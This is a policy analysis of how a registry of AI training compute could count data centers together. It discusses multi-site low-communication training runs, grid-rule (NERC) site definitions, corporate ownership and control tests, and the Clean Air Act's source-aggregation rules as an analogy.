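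Conventional training across buildings A and C at full speed needs about 3,300 Gbit/s. If the buildings exchanged data only every 100 steps, using 8 bits per number, the same job would need 1/200 of that, or about 17 Gbit/s. That is below both the 100 Gbit/s threshold in Executive Order 14110 and the 25 Gbit/s threshold in MIRI's draft agreement.

Google now uses such methods between its own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reported in April that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

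### What it costs in efficiency

Sites lose time while they exchange updates, and they may also learn less from each operation because their copies drift apart between exchanges.

In 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that eight workers could match conventional training while communicating 500 times less. Later tests were less favorable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that a developer using eight sites instead of one needs 1.5 times as many operations for the same result. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six, though Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

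Google's 2026 results look better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using either conventional training or eight separate groups of chips. The conventionally trained models averaged 70.1 percent on text tests and 58.7 percent on image tests, compared with 69.8 and 58.8 percent for those trained on separate groups. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because a model trained with a third less compute might score only slightly lower. They also report that the method improves relative to conventional training as models grow, but the largest model in these comparisons had only 9 billion parameters.

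### The largest public runs

Several groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections, using chips in many places. The totals below assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Total FLOP | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
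| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centers | 7 × 10^20 | 82% |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these by total computing. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time, which took 20 minutes, and then needed about 70 seconds to exchange updates. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, at 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. This compressed each update more than 146-fold.

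Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did during the run. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. The new model did worse on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a model with similar scores is far behind current frontier models.

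Orion-100B has more parameters but was only a two-day system test. It used a different method, which splits the model itself so that each participant needs only one accelerator (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). During the training phases, the test ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. It processed 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to show whether the method would produce a good model.

Frontier runs are much larger than Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's figures put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, a thousand times as many. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for recent years, they reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in mid-2026, or 5,000 times Covenant-72B. Even open models outside the frontier use more compute. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model that the group Open Athena began training in August.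 It uses 23 billion parameters per token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, so it needs about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

The compute used for training over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate it would catch up with frontier runs in five or six years, but Epoch AI doubts it will this decade, mainly because developers would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Another 20-fold increase in 2026 would have produced a run of about 10^25 operations, but neither Covenant-72B nor Orion-100B came close to that.

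### What a single-site rule would miss

In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, each of the 23 sites has between 300 and 800 MW, so a registry with a 50 MW threshold would include them all. But someone who assumed that the largest entry was the largest possible cluster would underestimate that cluster's capacity by a factor of 12. In 100 days, the full network could complete 5 × 10^28 operations, while its largest site could complete only about 4 × 10^27.

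The rule would miss more if a company had ten buildings like A in different states. None would have to register under a threshold of 50 MW or 10^20 FLOP/s, but together they would have 450 MW and 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40 percent of peak, they could complete 10^27 operations in 58 days. If low-communication training required 1.5 times as many operations, the run would take 87 days. A single building would need about 19 months to complete 10^27 operations.

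Covenant-72B poses a different problem because its chips had many owners. But 20 participants with eight B200s each have a combined peak of about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, less than a hundredth of the 10^20 threshold. A registry of places that could train frontier models does not need to include such a network yet.

### Four remedies

Drafters could respond in four ways. The table shows what an authority would learn from each, assuming a basic threshold of 50 MW or 10^20 FLOP/s.

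| Remedy | Two large linked sites | Ten buildings like A with one owner | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a company's sites | That one company controls both | That all ten exist and who controls them | Nothing |
| Report links between registered sites | That they are linked | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lower the site threshold to 10 MW | Nothing new | That all ten exist | Nothing |
| Make developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP | Which sites a reported run uses | Which sites a reported run uses | Nothing |

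A rule could add up the capacity of all the sites that a company can use for one training run. Since buildings A and C could train a model together over a 17 Gbit/s link, this would include almost every AI site that a large company controls. In practice, the rule would measure the company's total capacity.

That would still leave out most companies. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes 101,000 of them, so no more than about 155 companies could have done it. The authority could check totals against chip sales records.

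The rule would burden cloud companies with many small sites, which would have to keep a complete inventory even if they never trained a model across those sites. A minimum size per site, such as 10^18 FLOP/s or about 1,000 H100s, would remove most of that work. The rule would also need a legal test of which sites belong to the same company, and it wouldn't cover a network of independently owned sites.

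**Reporting links.** Requiring operators to report the links between their sites would add little work, because an operator that has paid for dedicated fiber knows where it goes and how much it can carry. This would work well for networks like Microsoft's. However, the operator would have to reveal part of its network map and update the entry when it adds capacity. A rule that covers only dedicated links between accelerator networks would miss low-communication training over ordinary connections. Reporting links also wouldn't bring any new site into the registry.

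Lowering the threshold to 10 MW would bring in all ten buildings. It would also bring in many operators not involved in multi-site training, and the authority still wouldn't know which sites work together. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that lower thresholds cost more to enforce because they cover more organizations.

To include each participant in Covenant-72B, a registry would need a threshold of about eight accelerators. A threshold that low, which is close to the one in MIRI's draft agreement, would bring in many university labs and small companies.

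**Developer reporting.** A rule could require the developer to report any training run above a set total and list every site it uses. This works regardless of who owns the sites or how they are connected. It adds little work, because the software that runs the job needs the same list. The list should include every site used at any point, since sites can join or leave during a run. In one test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues started with four groups of chips and temporarily raised the number to 16, which cut the training time by 38 percent.

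The main weakness is that the authority depends on the developer to report. A network open to anyone also needs a responsible organization, though for Covenant-72B the obvious candidate was Covenant AI, the company that ran it.

The duty must also define which work counts as part of the run. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by producing many answers and learning from their scores. Some sites can produce the answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while other sites update the model. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project with more than 800 machines, used about four times as much computing to produce answers as to update the model, according to Epoch AI. A developer who listed only the sites that updated the model would leave out about 80 percent of the run's computing.

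The developer's duty is the best way to find out which sites work together, and company totals are the best check on it. If a company reports no large runs but has ten sites like building A, the authority at least knows which company to ask. Reporting links takes little enough work to be worth requiring of sites that already have to register. Lowering the threshold for every site is the least efficient of the four remedies, and is hard to justify unless the authority has other reasons to want to know about small sites.

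## Whose buildings and chips are added together?

An authority can add up a company's sites only if the rule specifies which sites belong to that company. Different firms may own the land, the buildings, the power equipment and the chips in one AI data center, and the developer that trains models there may own none of them.

### The parties in one data center

The simplest form of sharing is colocation. According to Mission Critical Magazine's *Colocation Power Supply and Billing Disputes*, the landlord typically provides the building, power, cooling and racks, and the tenant usually brings its own servers. A tenant can rent a room, a cabinet or a single rack. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026) reports that more companies are choosing colocation because it is faster and cheaper than building their own data centers.

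The largest AI campuses involve more parties. At least six companies have a role in the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which was planned as eight buildings totaling about 1.2 GW.

| Role | At Abilene | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | The land and the main grid connection |
| Building owner | A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure | The buildings |
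| Builder and site manager | Crusoe | Construction, power equipment and cooling |
| Power supplier | The Texas grid, plus gas turbines on the site | Electricity |
| Chip owner and cloud operator | Oracle | The machines, and who may use them |
| Developer | OpenAI | The models it trains and runs there |

None of the three companies could easily complete a registration alone. Crusoe knows how much power the buildings can draw, Oracle knows which chips are in them, and OpenAI knows what the chips are used for.

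Even the company that operates the chips may not own them. xAI, which has large data centers around Memphis, leases some of its Nvidia chips from a fund managed by Valor Equity Partners. The fund is the legal owner, but xAI decides what runs on them. A registry that relied on invoices would list the fund instead of xAI, so it makes more sense to count leased chips as belonging to the company that controls their use.

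### Five aggregation tests

Which of the three hypothetical buildings are added together depends on the test. Suppose A and B have separate grid connections, and the fiber between A and C carries 4,000 Gbit/s. Developer Z rents all of B's chips from company Y and all of C's from cloud company X. The threshold is 50 MW or 10^20 FLOP/s, and a total equal to either figure meets it.

| What the buildings must share | Added together | Total | Who registers |
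|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A and B | 90 MW, 10^20 FLOP/s | The landlord |
| Grid connection | None | 45 MW, 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s each | Nobody |
| Network | A and C | 90 MW, 10^20 FLOP/s | X |
| Owner or controller of the chips | A and C | 90 MW, 10^20 FLOP/s | X |
| User | B and C | 90 MW, 10^20 FLOP/s | Z |

Location is the easiest criterion to check. A Florida law on electricity tariffs for large customers uses it with a 50 MW threshold. If several tenants on one campus reach 50 MW together, the whole site counts, even if each tenant is well below that. But if one customer has three 45 MW sites, the law tests each site separately. A registry with the same test would never add X's buildings A and C together. It would also list A and B as one place with 10^20 FLOP/s, although X and Y may be competitors who would never share a training run.

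Counting by grid connection suits a regulator who wants to know how much load one fault could disconnect, but the developer can influence the number of connections. If A and B shared a substation, they would have to register even if neither added any chips.

The network test includes A and C only because the link between them is fast, so X could avoid it by using a slower link and a training method that needs less communication.

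An ownership test doesn't have this problem, because X controls the chips in A and C however they are linked. But the test misses Z, who owns no chips but can use as many as X owns. It also misses corporate groups unless the rule covers parent companies as well as the company that signed the contract. If X and Y were subsidiaries of the same parent, the parent would control all three buildings and 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

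The user test best fits the concern about dangerous AI, since Z decides what to train, but it is also the hardest to apply. X knows only what Z rents in building C, and Y knows only about building B, so neither can tell that Z has reached the threshold. Z would have to report the total, or the authority would have to combine reports from both suppliers. Rentals also change often. A rule could ignore short ones, but at 40 percent of peak Z could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so any exemption should cover only much shorter rentals.

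### How the grid rule defines a site

NERC, the grid reliability body, has combined the first two tests in different ways.

| Version | What it adds together | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, September 2025 | Facilities at a single site, with one or more grid connections | Mainly utilities and grid operators |
| Draft, April 2026 | Load at a single grid connection | End-users and the companies that host them |
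| Draft, August 2026 | Buildings at a single location, with one or more grid connections | The site's owner and its operator |

The August draft therefore returned to an older idea. The alert's definition of a large load, quoted in Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, already included several facilities "at a single site".

#### The April draft: users and hosts

The April draft defined a computational load entity as "the end-user or the entity that hosts end-users", as long as it received power for computing. It set minimums of 1 MW of computing per entity and 20 MW in total at the connection.

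A 30 MW colocation building might have ten tenants, each using 2 MW for its servers. Every tenant would be an end-user with more than 1 MW and would contribute to a total above 20 MW. Read literally, the draft might have required the landlord and all ten tenants to register. The word "or" might instead mean that one registration was enough, but the definition doesn't specify which company had to register.

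According to a one-sentence summary by ERCOT, NERC's technical reasoning focused on the combined effect of these loads' size and electrical behavior. This is a good argument for counting tenants together, because a voltage dip can disconnect a whole building however many companies have servers in it, but it doesn't establish which of those companies should be responsible.

#### The August draft: owners and operators

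As Ampyx Cyber points out, the August draft moved the test for who is covered into the definition of a site. The question of whether a site exists and is large enough now comes first, and only then does anyone need to identify two parties:

- the Computational Load Owner, which "owns and maintains" the site
- the Computational Load Operator, which "operates" it

One company can presumably be both the owner and the operator. Tenants no longer appear in the definitions. The landlord of a 60 MW version of the colocation building would register as the owner, and also as the operator if the landlord's own staff run the power and cooling equipment.

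The draft standards divide the work similarly. According to Meier, owners would have to cooperate with grid studies, document that their computer models match the installed equipment, and record what happens at their circuit breakers during a disturbance. Operators would need a working line of communication with grid operators, and staff trained to follow the grid operators' instructions. One goal listed in NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Load* (2026) is to change the glossary to match the registration rules, so the wording of these definitions matters beyond registration.

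The division works less well when a tenant leases a whole building. Many such leases make the tenant responsible for maintenance. If Y had such a lease for building B, the landlord would own the site and Y would maintain it, so neither would do both. Landlords also may not know some of the required data, such as the expected use of the IT equipment, unless the lease obliges the tenant to provide it.

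#### What "single location" leaves open

The August definition, as Brinckman quotes it, gives no maximum distance and doesn't mention roads, property lines or common ownership. Meier's summary from the same month omits the words "at a single location". Without those words, nothing in the definition would limit how far apart the buildings could be.

Buildings A and B are next to each other and have the same landlord, so they are probably one location with 90 MW. Building C is 3 km away, which suggests a separate location, but distance alone can't distinguish one campus from two neighboring sites. The Abilene campus covers about 1,000 acres (4 square kilometers), and a square of that size measures nearly 3 km from corner to corner.

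It would also be less clear how to treat A and B if they were still side by side but had different landlords, each owning half of the site. The definition doesn't specify whether both landlords must register or whether A and B count as two exempt sites of 45 MW each. Unless the version NERC filed with FERC in November is more precise, NERC and its six regional bodies will have to decide such cases one at a time.

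For certain solar, wind and battery plants, NERC adds together equipment connected through a system designed mainly to deliver its power to "a common point of connection" (quoted in Henry and Quigley 2026, *Texas RE Update*). Solar panels several kilometers apart can therefore count as one plant. These plants must register if they contribute to a total of at least about 20 MW. This test is more precise than "single location", but applying it to data centers would bring back the April draft's problem with multiple connections.

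Henry and Quigley also quote the federal regulation behind the registry. It requires each "user, owner and operator" of the high-voltage grid to register, so NERC arguably could have kept large tenants in the registry as users. Leaving them out is reasonable for a grid rule, since grid operators mainly need someone who can answer the phone and operate the switches.

An AI registry needs to record who decides what the chips do, which may not be the company that owns or manages the building. Ampyx Cyber's *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions* advises companies to identify who manages AI workloads separately from who owns the facility, and warns that the party named in a registration record may not be the one that can make the decision. For Abilene, NERC's registry could list the building owner and the site manager without listing Oracle or OpenAI.

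### Counting by corporate parent

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited exports of advanced chips and had almost nothing to do with buildings. Its limits depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) had their headquarters, so a data center company in Germany with a parent in Singapore did not qualify for the treatment that German companies received.

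| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Approved company with headquarters in the US or one of 18 allied countries | At most 25% of its AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside the group. US companies also had to keep at least half in the US |
| Approved company with headquarters elsewhere, except in countries under a US arms embargo | The equivalent of about 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years |
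| Other buyers in a country outside the allied group | About 50,000 advanced GPUs for the whole country |

Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs did not count toward the national limit. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, most of which was due to take effect two days later.

Suppose X was an approved US company whose only chips were the 40,000 accelerators in buildings A and C. It could have placed about 3,000 more in one country outside the allied group, since 3,000 is just under 7 percent of the new total of 43,000. If X had added another 20,000 chips in the United States, its limit in that country would have risen to about 4,500. A company under such a rule therefore benefits from claiming as many chips at home as possible, including leased ones and those in joint ventures, whereas a company under a duty to register benefits from claiming as few as possible. A registry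 that used this approach would need a stricter definition of which chips belong to a company.

Counting by parent prevents a company from lowering its total by setting up a new subsidiary for each building. But a company total doesn't show where the chips are, so 100,000 accelerators in one hall look the same as 100,000 spread over 50 cities. The owner at the top of the chain also may not be the one in charge. If an investment fund holds majority stakes in two competing cloud companies, their chips would be added together even though the companies may never act as a group.

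### Joint ventures and double counting

Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture in October 2025 for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent, but Meta leases the buildings for its own use. A rule based on majority ownership would assign the campus to Blue Owl.

Lowering the ownership threshold might not help. Under the provisions on foreign-controlled customers in Florida's electricity law, anyone with at least 25 percent of a company's votes or profits is presumed to control it. Meta's share would be too small to meet even that threshold. However, the law also recognizes control by contract, which fits Meta's position much better. An AI registry should do the same and treat a company that leases and runs a whole campus as controlling that campus.

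In some ventures, both partners use the chips. Suppose X owns 60 percent and Y owns 40 percent of a fourth building, E, which is identical to the others. X also has A and C, and Y has B. The true total for the four buildings is 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

| How the rule counts building E | X's total (FLOP/s) | Y's total (FLOP/s) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full for each partner | 1.5 × 10^20 | 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^20 |
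| By share of ownership | 1.3 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Only for the majority partner | 1.5 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 |

Y reaches 10^20 FLOP/s only if building E counts in full for each partner. Y passes the 50 MW threshold even if E counts by share of ownership, because 40 percent of E's 45 MW brings Y's total to 63 MW. Counting E in full is safer if either partner can use the whole building, because a 40 percent owner may use all 20,000 chips for a month. If the contract permanently reserves a fixed part of the building for each partner, counting only the reserved part toward each partner's total would be more accurate.

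Counting E twice does no harm when the authority only wants to know who must register, but in this example it would inflate national statistics by a quarter. The authority can avoid this by giving each building an ID number and having every company list the ID numbers of the buildings it uses. It can then calculate company totals for the threshold and count each building once for the statistics. The ID numbers would also prevent double counting when a landlord and a tenant both report the same hall.

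The Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas*, a list of data centers registered for a tax exemption, already shows separate names and registration numbers for the owner, the occupant and the operator. At one data center, registered in February 2024, a single company fills all three roles and has a separate registration number for each.

### When no tenant reaches the threshold

Suppose a 60 MW colocation building has four unrelated tenants, each with 12 MW of IT load. At 1.8 kW per accelerator, each tenant has about 6,700 accelerators and 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. No tenant reaches 50 MW or 10^20 FLOP/s, but the building exceeds 50 MW.

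Four separate companies are unlikely to train a model together, which is a reason to leave such a building out of an AI registry, but one developer could still use all their chips by renting from each of them. That developer would have 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to complete 10^26 operations in about 43 days at 40 percent of peak.

The landlord is the best party to register the building, since it knows the total connected load and who the tenants are. Making the largest tenant register would be awkward, because that tenant has no right to information about its neighbors, and another tenant could become the largest next month. A rule that every tenant must register would bring in companies with a single rack.

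The landlord usually doesn't know which chips its tenants have installed, though, and tenants may not want to share this. A rule could have the landlord report the building's address, its connected load and the names of tenants above a minimum size. Those tenants would report their chips directly to the authority. The 1 MW minimum in NERC's April draft would work reasonably well as the minimum tenant size. It corresponds to about 560 of the accelerators in the example, or 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a tenant with one rack would not have to report.

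Subletting complicates this, because a tenant may rent its machines to a cloud company that rents them to someone else. The tenant should have to name any customer that controls more than the minimum. The landlord should be responsible only for its own list, so that it doesn't face a penalty when a tenant misreports its chips.

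## How do air-pollution permits decide what counts as one source?

US air law counts several pieces of equipment as one source of pollution if they belong to the same industry, stand on the same or neighboring land, and are under the same party's control. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted this three-part test in 1980, and companies, states and courts have argued about it ever since. A registry of AI data centers could borrow much of the test's approach to control, but the test's approach to distance is poorly suited to computing.

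### Why air law needs an aggregation rule

The Clean Air Act reserves its strictest permits for "major" sources. A company needs a New Source Review permit before building a major source or changing one in a way that significantly raises emissions. It also needs a Title V operating permit, which lists the plant's limits and monitoring duties.

The thresholds are in tons of pollution per year. For construction in areas with clean air, *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* in the online federal regulations (eCFR) sets a threshold of 100 tons for listed industries, such as steel mills and large steam power plants, and 250 tons for all others. Data centers are not on the list. The eCFR definition of a major source generally sets the threshold for operating permits at 100 tons, or 10 tons of any one hazardous pollutant.

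Data centers emit air pollution from the diesel generators they keep for power failures, and some also run gas turbines. Suppose buildings A, B and C each have 45 MW of diesel generators that emit 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. In 500 hours, each building's generators would emit about 149 tons. No building would reach 250 tons alone, but any two together would emit about 298 tons.

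### Where the three-part test came from

In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that EPA could not treat units as one source just because they were on adjoining land and had the same owner. Together, the units also had to fit Congress's phrase "building, structure, facility, or installation". The court told EPA to define those words using factors such as proximity and ownership.

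EPA's 1980 definition is still in the regulations. It combines all pollutant-emitting activities that meet three conditions:

- they "belong to the same industrial grouping"
- they are on "one or more contiguous or adjacent properties"
- they are under the control of the same person, or of persons under common control

Activities that fail any one condition are separate sources. EPA wanted the result to match what people ordinarily mean by a plant. According to the Sixth Circuit appeals court's decision in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012), EPA thought that proximity and ownership alone would combine too many unrelated activities, so it added the industry condition. It also considered asking whether activities worked together, but rejected that test as "highly subjective" and likely to require "numerous, fine-grained analyses".

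EPA deliberately set no maximum distance. It said only that it didn't intend to combine sites many miles apart along the same pipeline or transmission line.

### How close is "adjacent"?

"Contiguous" properties touch, but "adjacent" is vaguer. EPA officials soon began to call distant sites adjacent if they operated together, although the agency had rejected a test of that kind in 1980. The Sixth Circuit listed many of these decisions, including the following.

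| Year | Sites | Distance | Connection | EPA's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Two facilities that couldn't make products independently | 1.8 miles | Pipeline | One source |
| 1996 | Brewery and landfarm | 6 miles | Landfarm integral to the brewery | One source |
| 1997 | Pump station and production plant | 21.5 miles | Channel carrying raw materials | One source |
| 1999 | Mine and processing plant | 35 to 40 miles | Pipeline | Distance alone didn't rule out one source |
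| 1999 | Two bulk gas terminals | 0.9 miles | None | Separate sources |

#### Summit Petroleum

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas. Pipelines brought the gas from about 100 wells between 500 feet and 8 miles away. Summit owned the wells and pipelines but not the land between them. The plant could emit just under 100 tons a year, and counting the sulfur dioxide from any single well as part of the plant's emissions would have put it over the threshold for an operating permit.

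EPA decided that the plant and wells were one source because they worked together to make one product. The decision took nearly five years and at least 25 conference calls. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit overturned it by two votes to one, holding that "adjacent" refers only to physical closeness. EPA had argued that whether a distance is short depends on the purpose, since a mile is short for a driver but long for someone throwing a softball. The majority answered that the purpose shows only whether two places can do something together and doesn't change the distance between them. It sent the case back for EPA to decide whether the sites were physically close enough to be adjacent.

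Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. She accepted that some sites are too far apart to be adjacent however they are connected, but thought that how sites work together could help decide unclear cases. A dedicated pipeline physically connected Summit's wells to the plant, and at least a dozen wells seemed to be within a mile of the plant.

The majority's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better. EPA's difficulty was that it wanted to group sites by how they were connected, but had written a rule based on where they were located. A registry that wants to count data centers as one because a fiber link connects them should therefore mention the link in its rule, rather than rely on a phrase such as NERC's "single location."

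#### A quarter mile for oil and gas

EPA at first followed the ruling only in the states under that court's jurisdiction and kept considering function elsewhere. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down this policy in 2014 because EPA's regulations required national consistency.

EPA then defined "adjacent" more exactly for oil and gas in *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2016). Two separate surface sites are adjacent only if they are within a quarter mile (400 meters) of each other and share equipment, such as storage tanks. EPA measures the distance from the center of the equipment on each site. It required shared equipment because unrelated wells are often close together.

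A data center rule that copied this definition would need to specify whether a chain of buildings forms one source, which the oil and gas text doesn't do. In a row of eight, each building might be within a quarter mile of the next while the first and last were a mile apart.

#### The 2019 guidance

For every other industry, *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019) dropped function from the test. Anne Idsal, then acting head of EPA's air office, wrote that properties that don't touch are adjacent only if they are "nearby, side-by-side, or neighboring". A road or similar strip of land between them doesn't matter. The memo sets no distance because what counts as close may vary by industry.

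States with their own approved permit programs don't have to follow the memo, so the same arrangement of two sites could count as one source in one state and two in another. Idsal advised against reopening old decisions, especially where a company had counted two sites as one to offset new emissions with reductions and now wanted to separate them.

The National Tribal Air Association had a more basic objection to the draft. Its *Fact Sheet on EPA’s Interpreting “Adjacent” for New Source Review* (2018) warned that sources treated as separate would count as minor and avoid the stricter permits. That is a fair description of the effect on sites near the threshold. It is less clear that the older approach served tribes well, since its results were unpredictable and a single decision could take years.

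### What does "common control" mean?

A parent company controls its subsidiaries, but one business can also control another through a contract. In 1980 EPA took its definition of control from securities law: the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, a contract or otherwise. Officials later considered many other facts, including shared workers, managers and equipment. In some cases they found common control only because one business depended on another for its raw materials.

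EPA (2018) narrowed the test in a letter to Pennsylvania's environmental agency about Meadowbrook Energy, a company that planned to buy gas from a neighboring landfill, clean it and sell it as fuel. The landfill would supply much of Meadowbrook's gas, and Meadowbrook would usually take all the gas the landfill had to dispose of. But the landfill kept enough flares to burn all its gas itself, and Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers. Under the older approach, officials could have used these facts to argue either that the two were one source or that they were separate.

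The letter defines control as the power of one company to "dictate decisions" of another that affect which air rules apply to it or whether it complies. Influence isn't enough. If one company must process everything a second company produces, the second company's output affects the first one's emissions, but the first still decides how to run its equipment and whether to expand, so EPA would treat them as separate. Power over unrelated matters doesn't count either, so providing security guards for the site next door isn't control.

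EPA narrowed the test mainly because the older approach could produce results that were inconsistent, impractical and, in some cases, unfair in its view. For example, if the landfill and Meadowbrook were one source, a landfill manager might have to certify that Meadowbrook's equipment complied with the law without any access to it. The agency also warned companies against using the narrower test to divide one source artificially. Later that year, EPA (2018) applied the same test to another landfill-gas project, involving the energy company Ameresco.

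Sites with several owners cause similar disputes. At Plant Wansley in Georgia, different utilities owned adjacent groups of gas-fired generating units. The state found that the groups were under common control. Georgia Power (2008) petitioned EPA to reject this finding for all but two groups, which it operated itself. The 2018 test would favor Georgia Power unless one utility could dictate how another ran its units. An AI campus with several landlords or cloud companies would raise the same question of common control.

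### Industrial groups and support facilities

EPA identifies an industry by the first two digits of its Standard Industrial Classification code. A plant with several activities gets the code of its main activity, and support facilities take that code too. *Stationary Source Determinations*, from North Carolina's air-quality regulator (NCDAQ), describes a support unit as one that "conveys, stores, or otherwise assists" in making the main product.

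Power generation and data processing have different industry codes, but a gas plant built only to supply one data center would probably take the data center's code as a support facility. The two would still have to be adjacent and under common control to count as one source. In the Meadowbrook letter, EPA stressed that support matters only for the industry condition, because officials had sometimes treated it as evidence of control.

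A registry whose trigger is electrical power could use the support idea. If cooling equipment or storage servers are in a separate building but serve the AI hall next door, their load should count with the hall's. Otherwise an operator could lower the hall's registered power by moving the chillers to another building.

### Potential to emit

Air permits depend on what a source could emit as well as what it does emit. The eCFR defines "potential to emit" as the source's maximum capacity "under its physical and operational design". Pollution controls and limits on operating hours reduce that figure if the federal government can enforce them. After court decisions in 1995, EPA also began to accept some limits that only a state can enforce.

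The definition also resulted from *Alabama Power*. EPA had wanted to measure emissions as if a plant had no pollution controls, but the court required the agency to allow for controls built into the plant's design, according to ELR's *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979), a summary in a legal reporter.

The assumption about hours matters a lot for backup generators, which could run all year but normally run only during tests and power failures. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* quotes 1995 guidance that treats 500 hours a year as an appropriate default and allows a different figure if local conditions justify it. An operator can also accept a lower limit in its permit.

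| Hours a year that count | One building (tons) | A and B together (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,760 (the whole year) | 2,607 | 5,214 |
| 500 (EPA's default) | 149 | 298 |
| 400 (a limit in the permit) | 119 | 238 |

With a 400-hour limit, A and B would stay below 250 tons even if they counted as one source. Lawyers call a source that stays below the threshold because of such a limit a "synthetic minor" source.

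The closest equivalent in computing is specified peak speed, which also measures what the equipment could do. A cap on the number of installed accelerators, or on the capacity of the link between two buildings, is more realistic than a limit on operating hours. An enforceable limit on hours could work in principle. At 40 percent of peak, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s would complete 7.2 × 10^25 operations in 500 hours, which is below the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. But such a cluster would need 101,000 H100s, and nobody would buy that many to use them for only three weeks a year.

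Such limits would be of little use in a basic registry, because identifying the site, proving its capacity and keeping records for inspectors would be more work for the operator than registering. They make more sense where registration brings heavier duties, as it does with NERC. Even there, the limit should be harder to change than a software setting, since an operator can raise a chip's power limit in minutes. With a diesel generator, inspectors can check use against the hour meter and fuel deliveries.

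### Data centers and their generators in 2025 and 2026

EPA hasn't written a separate definition of a source for data centers. On December 11, 2025, it announced a web page for data center developers that collects its existing guidance (EPA, 2025). The page links to the Meadowbrook and Ameresco letters, the 2019 memo on adjacency and the guidance on generators.

Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* says that EPA's page explains how to avoid "major source" requirements and how to ensure that emissions from "nearby sites under common control" don't count together. The second point overstates what the guidance allows, because two data centers under common control are in the same industry, so their emissions do count together if the sites are close enough to be adjacent. The guidance helps a company whose sites are some distance apart, or one whose neighbor makes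 its own decisions.

Backup generators may also run more than they used to. In spring and summer 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders for periods of extreme heat. Some directed grid operators to have data centers run their own generators before the grid reached its most severe level of emergency. EPA treats this as emergency operation, so the hours don't count toward the 50 a year that its engine standards allow some emergency generators to run in non-emergency situations. EPA's position concerns the engine standards and doesn't change the 500-hour default for potential to emit.

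#### xAI's turbines

The best-known dispute is about equipment that runs every day. In 2024, xAI began powering its first Memphis data center partly with gas turbines, without an air permit. The local health department treated temporary turbines as exempt for their first 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs and argued that together they were a major source. In June 2025, it gave notice that it planned to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights group. The health department issued a permit for 15 turbines the following month.

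Much of that dispute was about whether a turbine that can be moved is a *stationary* source at all, which has to be decided before any turbines are counted together. According to Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026), EPA was considering in May whether to class some portable and truck-mounted units as mobile sources. If it did, developers could avoid New Source Review for those units, however many stood on one site. An AI registry could open a similar gap by exempting temporary installations, since operators can put accelerators in shipping containers. Counting accelerators wherever they are connected and running would be safer.

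#### Power plants that serve one data center

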